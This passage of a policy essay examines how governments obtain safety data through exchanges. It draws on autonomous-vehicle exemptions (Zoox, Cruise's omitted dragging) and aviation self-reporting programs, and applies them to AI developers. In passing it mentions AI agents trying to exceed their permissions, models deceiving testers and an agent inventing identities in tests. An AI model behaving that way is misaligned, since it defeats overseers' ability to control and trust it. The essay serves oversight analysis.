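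NHTSA then improved the other routes. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency opened special exemptions to vehicles built in the United States in April 2025 and announced a faster process for general exemptions that June. The agency had previously tried to write one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life, which was difficult when the software kept changing. It now attaches a permanent condition that lets it issue "operational authorizations", which it can expand as the technology improves or change if problems arise. It also published guidance on what to include in an application, to save months of follow-up questions. In July 2026 it added a rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption was granted.

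For companies that needed exemptions, these changes probably had the same effect on AV STEP as the second route has in the invented example. NHTSA said that its newer initiatives, including the expanded exemption program, served its aims better, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. By then, a company could get permission to operate without joining a program that published much of its data.

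But the new routes can't explain the original objections, because the Alliance sent its comments on 17 March 2025, more than a month before NHTSA announced the first of the changes. Companies with ordinary cars had little to gain from AV STEP anyway, because they didn't need an exemption by any route. Politics probably mattered too. The new administration wanted fewer regulatory barriers, and it may have improved the other routes partly because it didn't want to pursue its predecessor's program. AV STEP never opened, so the "sparse participation" was a forecast that relied heavily on comments from companies that wanted lighter terms.

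Exemptions may soon lose their value. NHTSA is rewriting its standards for brakes, windshield wipers and other equipment to fit cars without drivers. Once it finishes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The change is reasonable, because it makes little sense to require a brake pedal in a car that nobody drives, but it will also leave NHTSA without the privilege to which it now attaches conditions. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards, so it may end up paying for some of the data it once hoped to get through exemptions.

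### Zoox's exemption

NHTSA's grant to Zoox shows that companies will accept conditions to get an exemption they badly want. Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. In August 2025 it received a demonstration exemption, the first for American-built vehicles under the expanded program, but this exemption covered only listed vehicles in a particular project. Zoox needed a general exemption to run a commercial service.

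NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption from parts of eight safety standards, effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but it can't sell them to the public. It must report on issues such as crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA plans to change the conditions in response to the vehicles' performance. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption over serious safety problems.

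NHTSA also obtained information before it granted anything. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. The public file includes Zoox's answers to the agency's questions, and in March 2026 the agency asked for comments on possible conditions.

In the participation condition, V was large because Zoox had no other good way to run its existing design commercially. Waymo's current fleet doesn't need this approval (Transport Topics, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*), so the same exemption would have been worth almost nothing to Waymo. Exemptions get data from companies with unusual vehicles, which aren't necessarily the vehicles that are most dangerous or drive the most miles.

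The adjustable terms give Zoox a continuing reason to cooperate. If NHTSA had granted everything at the start, Zoox would have had little left to gain from supplying more data. Instead, Zoox can later ask to drive in a larger area or in harder conditions, and NHTSA can ask for evidence each time. But Zoox may be reluctant to report problems that could delay an expansion.

NHTSA used the conditions on an exemption from equipment standards to get data about software. The waived standards cover equipment such as windshield wipers, lamps and mirrors, and Morrison was satisfied that Zoox's equipment exceeded them. But he still wanted to make sure that the self-driving system would "operate appropriately", which no federal standard covers.

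### Why AI models are different

Anyone in the United States can release a general-purpose AI model without a formal permit. The government therefore has no permit to trade for evaluation data, and no rule against release that it could waive for a developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in roughly the same position as Waymo under AV STEP. They can operate without the program, so V is limited to things like reputation and good relations with officials.

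Those were enough for the testing agreements with CAISI, which doesn't require developers to pay for an independent assessment or file quarterly reports for publication. Carmakers' response to AV STEP suggests how AI developers might react if CAISI added those requirements without offering anything new.

Official approval can be valuable even without a formal permit. After negotiating their releases with several agencies in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic might give the government a lot of data in exchange for a quick and predictable answer. But they can't easily judge the value of that answer while the government's terms are unpublished, and they may suspect that officials are creating delays so they can demand data for removing them.

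Congress could ban the release of certain models without a permit. Developers would then have to provide evaluation data to enter the market, as self-driving car companies do in California. For developers already selling such models, this would be much closer to a legal duty than to an offer, since they would lose an existing business if they refused. If Congress could pass such a law, it could also require the data directly.

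Developers do need other permits, such as those to build data centres and power plants. NHTSA's use of Zoox's exemption suggests that a government could attach conditions about models to these permits, much as Executive Order 14141 did with leases. But the connection between the permit and the models would be weaker, because Zoox's software drives the vehicle that NHTSA exempted, while a developer can run its models in other buildings.

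## Protection from penalties as payment, as in aviation safety reporting

A government can also get information by promising not to punish whoever supplies it. The United States has done this in aviation for 50 years. Pilots, mechanics and airlines that report their own mistakes can avoid fines and suspensions they would otherwise risk. Several proposals for AI would offer developers a similar exchange, but with protection from lawsuits or state laws.

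### Reports to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for American aviation. It can fine pilots or suspend their licences, which gives them a reason to hide mistakes from it. The largest reporting program therefore collects reports through NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no power to punish pilots.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew reported a dangerous incident to their company, which had no way to tell other airlines, according to NASA (2021). TWA flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances that December. In response, the FAA started a reporting program the following May, and in April 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funds ASRS and provides the protection from penalties, while NASA runs it.

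Reporters get two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation that NASA (2016) quotes, the FAA can't use a report in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the violation in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists four conditions under which it won't impose a fine or a suspension:

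- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the past five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

Suppose a pilot at Los Angeles International Airport mistakes a closed strip of pavement for a taxiway in heavy rain and turns towards it. That evening, the pilot fills in a form on NASA's website. Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, screen the report within five working days, and one of them may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the part of the form with the pilot's name and sends it back as proof of filing. If the FAA later opens a case, the pilot can show the agency this slip.

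Meanwhile, NASA sends the airport a notice that describes the hazard but not the pilot. The pilot is invented, but NASA did send the airport a notice about its taxiway markings in 2023. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It planned to enlarge the painted "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. NASA couldn't have ordered the change, because it can only pass on warnings. Once the analysts finish with a report, they destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database with the names removed.

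### Reports to employers and to the FAA

Two other programs involve the regulator more directly in reporting. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the rules for employees of participating companies, and FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets out the rules for the companies.

| Program | Who reports | Relief | Main exclusions | Who can read the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
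| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Individuals, to NASA | No fine or suspension | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations | NASA, then the public without names |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Employees, to their company | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report | Crimes, drugs and alcohol, falsification, reckless or deliberate acts | A committee of company, union and FAA |
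| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) | Companies, to the FAA | No FAA action | Reckless or deliberate acts, doubts about the company's competence | The FAA |

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee with one member each from the company, the FAA and usually a union decides whether to accept a report. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. If the committee accepts a report, the employee who filed it must complete any retraining the committee asks for or lose the protection from penalties.

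How much a rejected report can hurt the person who wrote it depends on why it was rejected. If the committee finds a crime or a deliberate lie, the FAA can use everything in the report as evidence. If it finds recklessness, the FAA generally gets only the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to investigate for itself. A pilot who reports a mistake, wrongly thinking it was innocent, therefore doesn't give the FAA a full written admission.

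Companies face stricter conditions under the VDRP. A company must notify the FAA within 24 hours of finding a violation, and normally before the FAA learns of it another way. It must stop the violation immediately, agree with the FAA on a lasting fix, and later audit whether the fix worked. If the FAA rejects the disclosure, it can use the whole report against the company. This discourages frivolous disclosures but makes reporting risky for a company that isn't sure it qualifies.

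Since 2007 the FAA has also had a system for spotting patterns across airlines, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It pools reports from airlines' voluntary programs with other safety data, and only authorised users can search the confidential parts, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2013), the Transportation Department's internal auditor. Any protection from penalties has already been settled under the programs that feed ASIAS, which grants none itself. By September 2020 it had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said covered 99% of airline operations.

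### What the reports have achieved

ASRS averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. People in aviation evidently trust it, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But the counts are a poor measure of danger. They rose 22-fold over those decades without flying becoming 22 times more dangerous. In 2020, annual reports fell from about 108,000 to 66,000 because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft, not because flying had become much safer.

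From 2014 to 2023, about 930,000 reports produced roughly 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600. That seems low, though several reports can describe the same event and researchers also use the database. Some alerts concern hazards that punishing pilots would never have revealed. In 2023, for example, one alert concerned two FAA charts, one for pilots and one for controllers, that showed aircraft circling in different directions while waiting near the same navigation beacon. The FAA promised a correction.

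It is much harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. Accidents became rarer in the decades when reporting grew, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved. In 2015 the FAA adopted a policy of dealing with many violations through counselling and training rather than penalties. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had not evaluated whether the policy improved safety. Only three of its eight relevant offices had begun to study the effects, and officials mostly relied on examples of success.

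Disclosure programs have also failed. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told an FAA inspector that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The inspector should have made sure the airline grounded them. Instead he encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure, which would spare it any penalty, and the aircraft kept flying. Over eight days they made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

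DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest Airlines and the FAA office that oversaw it. Southwest's manager for disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had once reported to the inspector now handling them. The FAA had also accepted repeated disclosures of similar violations without checking that Southwest had fixed the cause, so it kept waiving penalties for the same information without making anyone safer.

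The FAA later tightened the rules. A manager must now agree before an inspector accepts or closes a disclosure, and the agency must check whether an earlier violation had the same root cause. But such rules depend on the people who apply them. An FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure program, including two accidents in 2019.

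ASAP once gave pilots protection from penalties in return for information the government would have obtained anyway. In January 2006, a running engine killed a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, while he was looking for an oil leak. The two pilots at the controls filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) objected that the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes, examine every accident anyway. The FAA's member of the committee was a former pilot for the same airline.

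The auditors worried that some committees treated ASAP as an amnesty, while many pilots, according to their union, saw the extra training that followed a report as a punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair, US Airways and Delta left their programs for a time over how companies treated people who had reported. Retraining a pilot who has made a mistake is sensible, but the program won't get reports if pilots refuse to use it.

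The same audit found that the FAA wasn't combining ASAP reports to look for national trends. The airlines held the records, and the FAA received quarterly summaries that mostly gave the number of reports, not their contents. ASIAS was supposed to solve this, but the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that FAA inspectors still couldn't see ASIAS's national trend information, and the agency didn't expect to add full predictive abilities until 2025.

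### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Pilots had been reporting close calls between helicopters and airliners there for years, and automated systems had recorded far more.

| Record of encounters near the airport | Period | Number |
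|---|---|---|
| Reports of near midair collisions in an FAA database | Since 1987 | 30 |
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Radar records of helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Automated records of helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |

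The first figure comes from NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near-misses at Reagan Airport* (2025) and includes encounters with any kind of aircraft. Most of the others come from the NTSB's investigation, whose analysis its chair, Homendy, presented in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). In March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the largest number came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final analysis gives the same monthly rate, 390, for an FAA system that detects risky encounters automatically.

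The automated system recorded about 260 times as many encounters per month as pilots reported through ASAP. This comparison makes pilots look worse at reporting than they were, because a helicopter nearly a nautical mile away may have been in plain sight and posed no danger. The aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 of the 15,214 encounters, according to Michigan Public (2025), or about two a month, which is not far above the rate of ASAP reports. The 85 ASAP reports cover a different period and may include few of these encounters, but pilots seem to have reported dangerous encounters often enough for someone to notice a pattern.

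The automated records showed where encounters clustered and how often they happened, without depending on anyone's willingness to report, but the FAA made little use of them. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the system flagged 874 events around the airport for staff to review, and staff classed none as a near midair collision. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but an encounter can be dangerous even when no one has. ASIAS could have used the automated data too, but its staff did not actively monitor it.

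Some of the organisations that could have acted never saw the evidence. The airline that operated the jet belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see the automated records. The Army didn't belong to ASIAS and had no working system for its pilots to report close calls. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

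After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route where the 2025 crash later happened. The FAA rejected the proposal, and the controllers never learned why. They also suggested marking risky spots on pilots' charts, and the FAA replied that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause of the crash.

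The protection from penalties worked at least in part here. Controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through their own confidential program between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so, though some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. But the FAA was slow to act on the reports. It runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so many of the warnings were about its own operations and would have been expensive to act on. A government that receives reports about AI models it already uses or has publicly endorsed could be similarly slow to act.

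The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters between aircraft objectively and publish a database of them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be automatic counts from developers' logs, such as how often an agent tried to exceed its permissions. A government that relied only on the incidents companies chose to report would probably get a much smaller number, and it couldn't tell whether a low number meant that the model was safe or that the company had left incidents out.

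### How much of this carries over to AI

Protection from a penalty is worth roughly the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being penalized. A pilot who would lose $40,000 in pay from a suspension, and who sees a 10% chance that the FAA will discover a mistake, should value protection at about $4,000. Filling in a form might take an hour. In the participation condition, V is far above C + L, and pilots report in large numbers.

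The FAA can offer protection from penalties because its threat to impose them is credible. Its *Compliance Program* reserves fines and suspensions for people who can't or won't comply. AI developers face much weaker penalties from regulators. Much of what a government would want to hear about, such as a model deceiving its testers, may not be illegal. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but this is less than 1% of the cost of building a leading model. If a developer had a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, protection would be worth $100,000, and few companies would open their internal records for that.

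Lawsuits are a bigger threat to developers, but the agency that wants the data can't stop them. The FAA controls most of the penalties that pilots fear, so its promise to waive them is valuable. CAISI has no penalties to waive. If a developer told CAISI about a dangerous flaw, a state attorney general or anyone harmed by the flaw could still sue over it. Only legislatures can offer broad protection from such lawsuits, and they move too slowly to grant it for each report.

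Individual engineers would need a different reward for reporting problems. AI engineers have no licence to lose, as pilots do, and the government is unlikely to fine one for a badly configured filter. An engineer who reports a problem has more to fear from the company, which could fire them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so protection from the employer would matter most. ASAP offers some of this protection, since a company generally can't discipline people on the basis of their reports, but companies join voluntarily and unions help run it. AI developers would have to accept similar limits, or a law would have to impose them.

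An AI developer's report is also harder to anonymize than a pilot's. When NASA removes a pilot's name, hundreds of thousands of people could still have written the report. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of an unusual training failure might immediately identify the company, and perhaps the team. An intermediary could make the details vaguer, but the government would need those details to understand the failure.

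Like NASA, CAISI has the advantage of not regulating the companies it works with. But NASA built its reputation over decades and destroys original reports, while CAISI shares its findings with national-security agencies and has struggled to keep a director. The Frontier Model Forum would be closer to the companies, perhaps too close to press them for more information. A new body could copy NASA's procedures from the start, but it would have to earn trust before it received the most damaging reports.

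The rule against protecting deliberate acts would exclude more in AI than in aviation. Most pilots who fly at the wrong altitude do so by accident, whereas the most worrying facts in a developer's records could easily be about decisions, such as releasing a model despite a failed test. Protecting records of such decisions would reward recklessness, but excluding them would leave the government without some of the records it most wants. A company might also reasonably ask whether misbehaviour by an agent, such as inventing identities in UK AISI's tests, counts as deliberate. The natural answer is to look at what the company's staff knew and did, which would let a developer report its model's misconduct as an accident.

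Relief from penalties is therefore most promising for accidental breaches of existing rules. Suppose a developer discovers that it has been running a model for a week with a required safeguard switched off by mistake. A regulator could apply the VDRP's terms and waive the fine if the developer reports the problem within 24 hours, restores the safeguard, and proves that the fix works. Honest reporting would still depend on the company expecting a worse outcome if it hid the problem. The regulator would also learn about a kind of mistake that other developers could be making.

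### Relief from state law

AI companies and lawmakers have mostly proposed something broader than protection from penalties. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership, which a remodelled US AI Safety Institute could have run. Developers would give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned, and in return they would get relief from state AI rules. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures at the time.

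This would be a true exchange if only participating companies got relief from state laws. That relief could be worth a lot to them, since complying with dozens of different laws is expensive. The count of 781 bills overstates its value, though, because most state bills never become law.

The government would have gained less than it seems. OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to its models, so part of its offer was something it already provided for free. Some state laws, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also require companies to report evaluation data. If federal relief cancelled those requirements, the government would lose compulsory data in exchange for voluntary data. It could avoid this by keeping the state reporting rules, which Lehane now supports, and offering relief only from other state rules.

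An executive agency can't exempt developers from state laws alone, because overriding those laws generally takes an act of Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. The House version didn't require developers to provide any evaluation data. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again without asking companies for data. If either approach had removed the state laws, developers would have been free of them without sharing data, and the federal government would have had nothing to trade under OpenAI's plan.

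### Protection from lawsuits

Other bills would protect developers from lawsuits over harm. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had private organisations certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a stronger defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The developer would have shown its evidence mainly to the certifier, so the government would have learned much less than it does by testing models itself.

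The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, has more explicit terms. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and update its documentation within about a month of discovering a new way the model fails. Reckless developers would lose the protection. The update rule is a good idea because it gives a company a continuing reason to disclose problems, much like the VDRP's 24-hour deadline. But the company would still be describing its own product, and the most sensitive test results would probably stay private.

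Protection from lawsuits also differs from the aviation bargain in who bears the loss. When the FAA waives a fine, it gives up its own money, and passengers can still sue the airline. A liability shield takes legal claims away from people injured by a model, who had no part in the deal and may get nothing from the data.

A liability shield can also make injuries more likely. If a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $3 billion in harm, and the developer would have to pay for that harm, its expected loss is $30 million. A $10 million safeguard that halves the risk would save the developer $15 million, so it is worth buying. If a shield cut the damages in half, the safeguard would save only $7.5 million, less than its price. Certification could prevent this by requiring the safeguard, but only if the certifier knew it was needed.

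Supporters of such shields reasonably argue that the threat of lawsuits discourages candour. A company's lawyers may well advise it not to write down a suspected flaw, let alone send it to a government. But a legislature could copy the narrower half of the ASRS bargain, under which the FAA can't use the report itself but can act on evidence from elsewhere. Courts would refuse to admit what a developer had told CAISI, but an injured person could still sue using other evidence. That person would be no worse off than if the developer had kept quiet, and CAISI would know about the flaw.

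## Whether the data would be true and complete

Protecting a report from lawsuits makes honesty cheaper, but a company may still have good reasons to leave things out. The data can fail the government in four ways:

- False reports. A developer writes that its model failed a test of hacking ability when the model passed.
- True but selected reports. A developer runs ten tests and sends the seven with reassuring results.
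- Weak tests. A developer spends two days looking for a danger that would take a month to find, and truthfully reports finding nothing.
- Missing data. A developer gets a building permit in return for next year's incident records and never sends them.

Laws against lying to officials mainly deter false reports. A company seldom needs to lie, because it can keep a government just as ignorant by choosing which results to report or by running weak tests. Missing data is the easiest problem to notice, but the government may already have granted the privilege by the time it notices.

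### Why silence does not always give a company away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will reveal everything without any pressure. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. In their models, a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it for free. The seller may stay silent but can't lie.

In a hypothetical example, four developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test. The government knows these four scores but not which developer has which, and it rewards each developer according to the score it expects. If no one reveals a score, it expects the average, 60, from each. The developer with 90 does better by revealing its score. The other three now average 50, so the developer with 70 reveals its score too. That leaves an average of 40, so the developer with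 50 does the same. The developer with 30 gains nothing by revealing its score, but the government can now infer it. Economists call this unraveling.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several fail for AI. For instance, disclosure can hurt a developer, because test records can help rivals or embarrass the company. If revealing a score sets each developer back the equivalent of 15 points, the developers with 90 and 70 still do it. The developer with 50 would end up with 35, less than the 40 it gets if it and the developer with 30 both stay silent. The government then can't tell the mediocre model from the bad one.

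Developers also don't fully know how dangerous their own models are. *Certification Design with Common Values* explains Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers have no information, sellers with unfavorable information can hide among them. So a developer that reports nothing about biological weapons may have found something alarming or may never have looked.

The theory also assumes a single scale of quality. A model can be harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking, so its developer can disclose the first fact and withhold the second. Developers may also share a reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Even a company whose brand was less harmful than others did not want to publicise long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI developers could similarly fear that one company's frank report about a deceptive model would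 bring regulation on them all.

Unraveling also needs an audience that treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. People played 45 rounds in both roles, with a new random partner each time. Even so, guessers consistently overestimated the numbers their partners withheld, and many players took advantage of this by staying silent.

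Guesses improved when guessers learned how often players had revealed each number, and also when they saw the true number after every round. Telling them the average of the revealed numbers made no difference. Officials who negotiate with AI developers for a living are presumably more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but they rarely learn the truth afterwards, so they get little of the feedback that improved the guesses.

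An exchange works quite well against companies withholding all their data, because a company that sends no data gets no privileges. It works less well when a company withholds only some records, because officials can't notice that a record is missing unless they know it exists.

Requiring a company to hand over all its test results can also lead it to test less. Dranove and Jin describe this result, from work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. For AI, the obvious answer is to agree on the tests in advance. To get the privilege, a developer would have to spend, say, four weeks on a named set of hacking tests and send all the results, so it couldn't avoid bad results by not testing. Tests agreed in advance only cover dangers that officials already know to ask about.

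### The honesty condition

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why rewarding people for reporting their own violations can make sense even for a government that cares only about preventing harm. The government doesn't have to spend money finding the people who come forward. Those people also face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

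Suppose a company that broke a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $5 million, so its expected fine is $1 million. If the government fines companies that confess just under $1 million, this company should confess. The offer barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about $1 million whether or not it plans to confess.

The discount, like the protection for pilots, works only if the government might have caught the company anyway. Fines for AI developers are often small or absent, but a company that has a privilege can still lose it. A company that cares only about money will hide a bad result if

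G > p(F + V)

where G is the gain from hiding it, p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and V is the value of the privilege it would lose. This is the honesty condition turned around: honest reporting pays only when p(F + V) is larger than G.

In another invented example, a developer finds a serious flaw just before a launch. Hiding the flaw avoids a delay that would cost $10 million, so G is 10. If caught, the developer would pay a $5 million fine and lose a privilege worth $30 million, so F + V is 35. Hiding the flaw is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 0.29. The expected loss is $7 million at a chance of 0.2, which is less than the $10 million gain, and rises to $14 million at 0.4.

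Without the privilege, the developer would hide the flaw even if it were certain to be caught, because hiding the flaw would save $10 million and being caught would cost $5 million. This is a reason to prefer exchanges to weak reporting laws. A faster grid connection, for example, could be worth far more to a developer than SB 53's maximum fine.

But V counts only if the government can still revoke the privilege and is willing to. If the developer has already enjoyed $24 million of its $30 million privilege, it has only $6 million left to lose. At a 0.4 chance of being caught, the expected loss falls to $4.4 million, and hiding flaws becomes profitable again. G also tends to be largest for the worst flaws, which a government most wants to know about.

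### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, lost its California permits after its account of a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

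Three agencies heard from Cruise the next day: NHTSA, the California DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

| Agency | What Cruise supplied on 3 October | Fuller account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A briefing and a written report that omitted the dragging, and a full video | Corrected report, 3 November | $1.5 million, plus a separate $500,000 criminal fine |
| California DMV | A video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped | Full video, 13 October | Suspension of deployment and driverless testing permits |
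| CPUC | A phone call describing only an immediate stop | Full video, 19 October | $112,500 |

The omission came out because the agencies talked to each other. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV's request for a longer video then alerted the CPUC's staff, according to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). If each agency had kept its dealings with Cruise to itself, the DMV might have learned of the movement much later.

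Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Cruise had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably spoiled the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

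That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise chose and paid the investigators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The charge concerned the written report, in which Cruise was specifically asked for post-crash details. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day it submitted that report, but its follow-up report on 11 October still left out the dragging.

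Much of what Cruise told the agencies was true. The other driver did cause the first collision, and the car did stop. But Cruise's account left out what happened next, so the case is more useful for understanding selective reporting than fabrication. The CPUC's rules suit this problem because a company can break them by omitting an essential fact, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

The three fines came to about $2.1 million. The CPUC's fine was the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. Losing the permits did much more damage because it ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Cruise soon paused its operations nationwide, and its chief executive left. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, according to ABC News'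 *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. The omission was therefore probably only part of the reason.

In terms of the honesty condition, V was far larger than F, and the chance of being caught was close to 1 because a federal agency already had the video. Hiding the dragging was therefore strongly against the company's interests. Quinn Emanuel blamed the failure on poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. Companies in a crisis don't necessarily weigh their incentives, so a government can set those incentives correctly and still receive a misleading report.

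The case also exposed other gaps. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail about the role of its self-driving system. Those crashes were minor, but the gaps might have gone unnoticed without the scandal. The order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

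### Paying for delivery or for good results

A government can grant a privilege to any company that delivers test results, or only to companies whose results are good. These two conditions affect companies' honesty very differently.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example keeps its $30 million privilege only if its model passes a safety test. Reporting the flaw would then cost it the privilege as well as the $10 million delay, so G rises to 40. Being caught would cost it only $35 million, so it would gain by hiding the flaw even if detection were certain. If the developer instead earns the privilege by running the agreed test and sending whatever it finds, G stays at 10 and a 0.4 chance of being caught is enough to deter hiding.

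Rewarding good results also encourages companies to retry until they succeed. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of at least one pass. It can send that result without stating anything false. Dranove and Jin describe similar behaviour elsewhere, such as hospitals avoiding the sickest patients to improve their published scores.

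Sometimes a government has to reward good results. California shouldn't allow a dangerous car on its roads just because the company was candid, and Arbel's safety certificates would mean little if every developer could get one by filing a report. But land, grid connections and testing slots don't have to depend on how safe a model is. A government can grant them in exchange for delivering the data, whatever the results, and leave decisions about safety to a separate process. This reduces the incentive to hide bad results but doesn't remove it, because developers will still worry that those results could lead to restrictions.

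A company rewarded for delivery may still deliver something useless. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when American state and local governments asked AI vendors to describe their products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of these governments, uses a form called the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. Vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members generally have to complete one, and the coalition checks mainly that they have filled it in.

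The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two experts scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information) on several topics. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data.

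Vendors gave no performance results in 21 forms, though in 18 of those they mentioned a measure. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products or repeat a test. When asked about performance, some vendors answered with the time their customers would save.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors saw the forms partly as advertising, because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list. They worried that competitors would read the forms or obtain them through public records requests, and one vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

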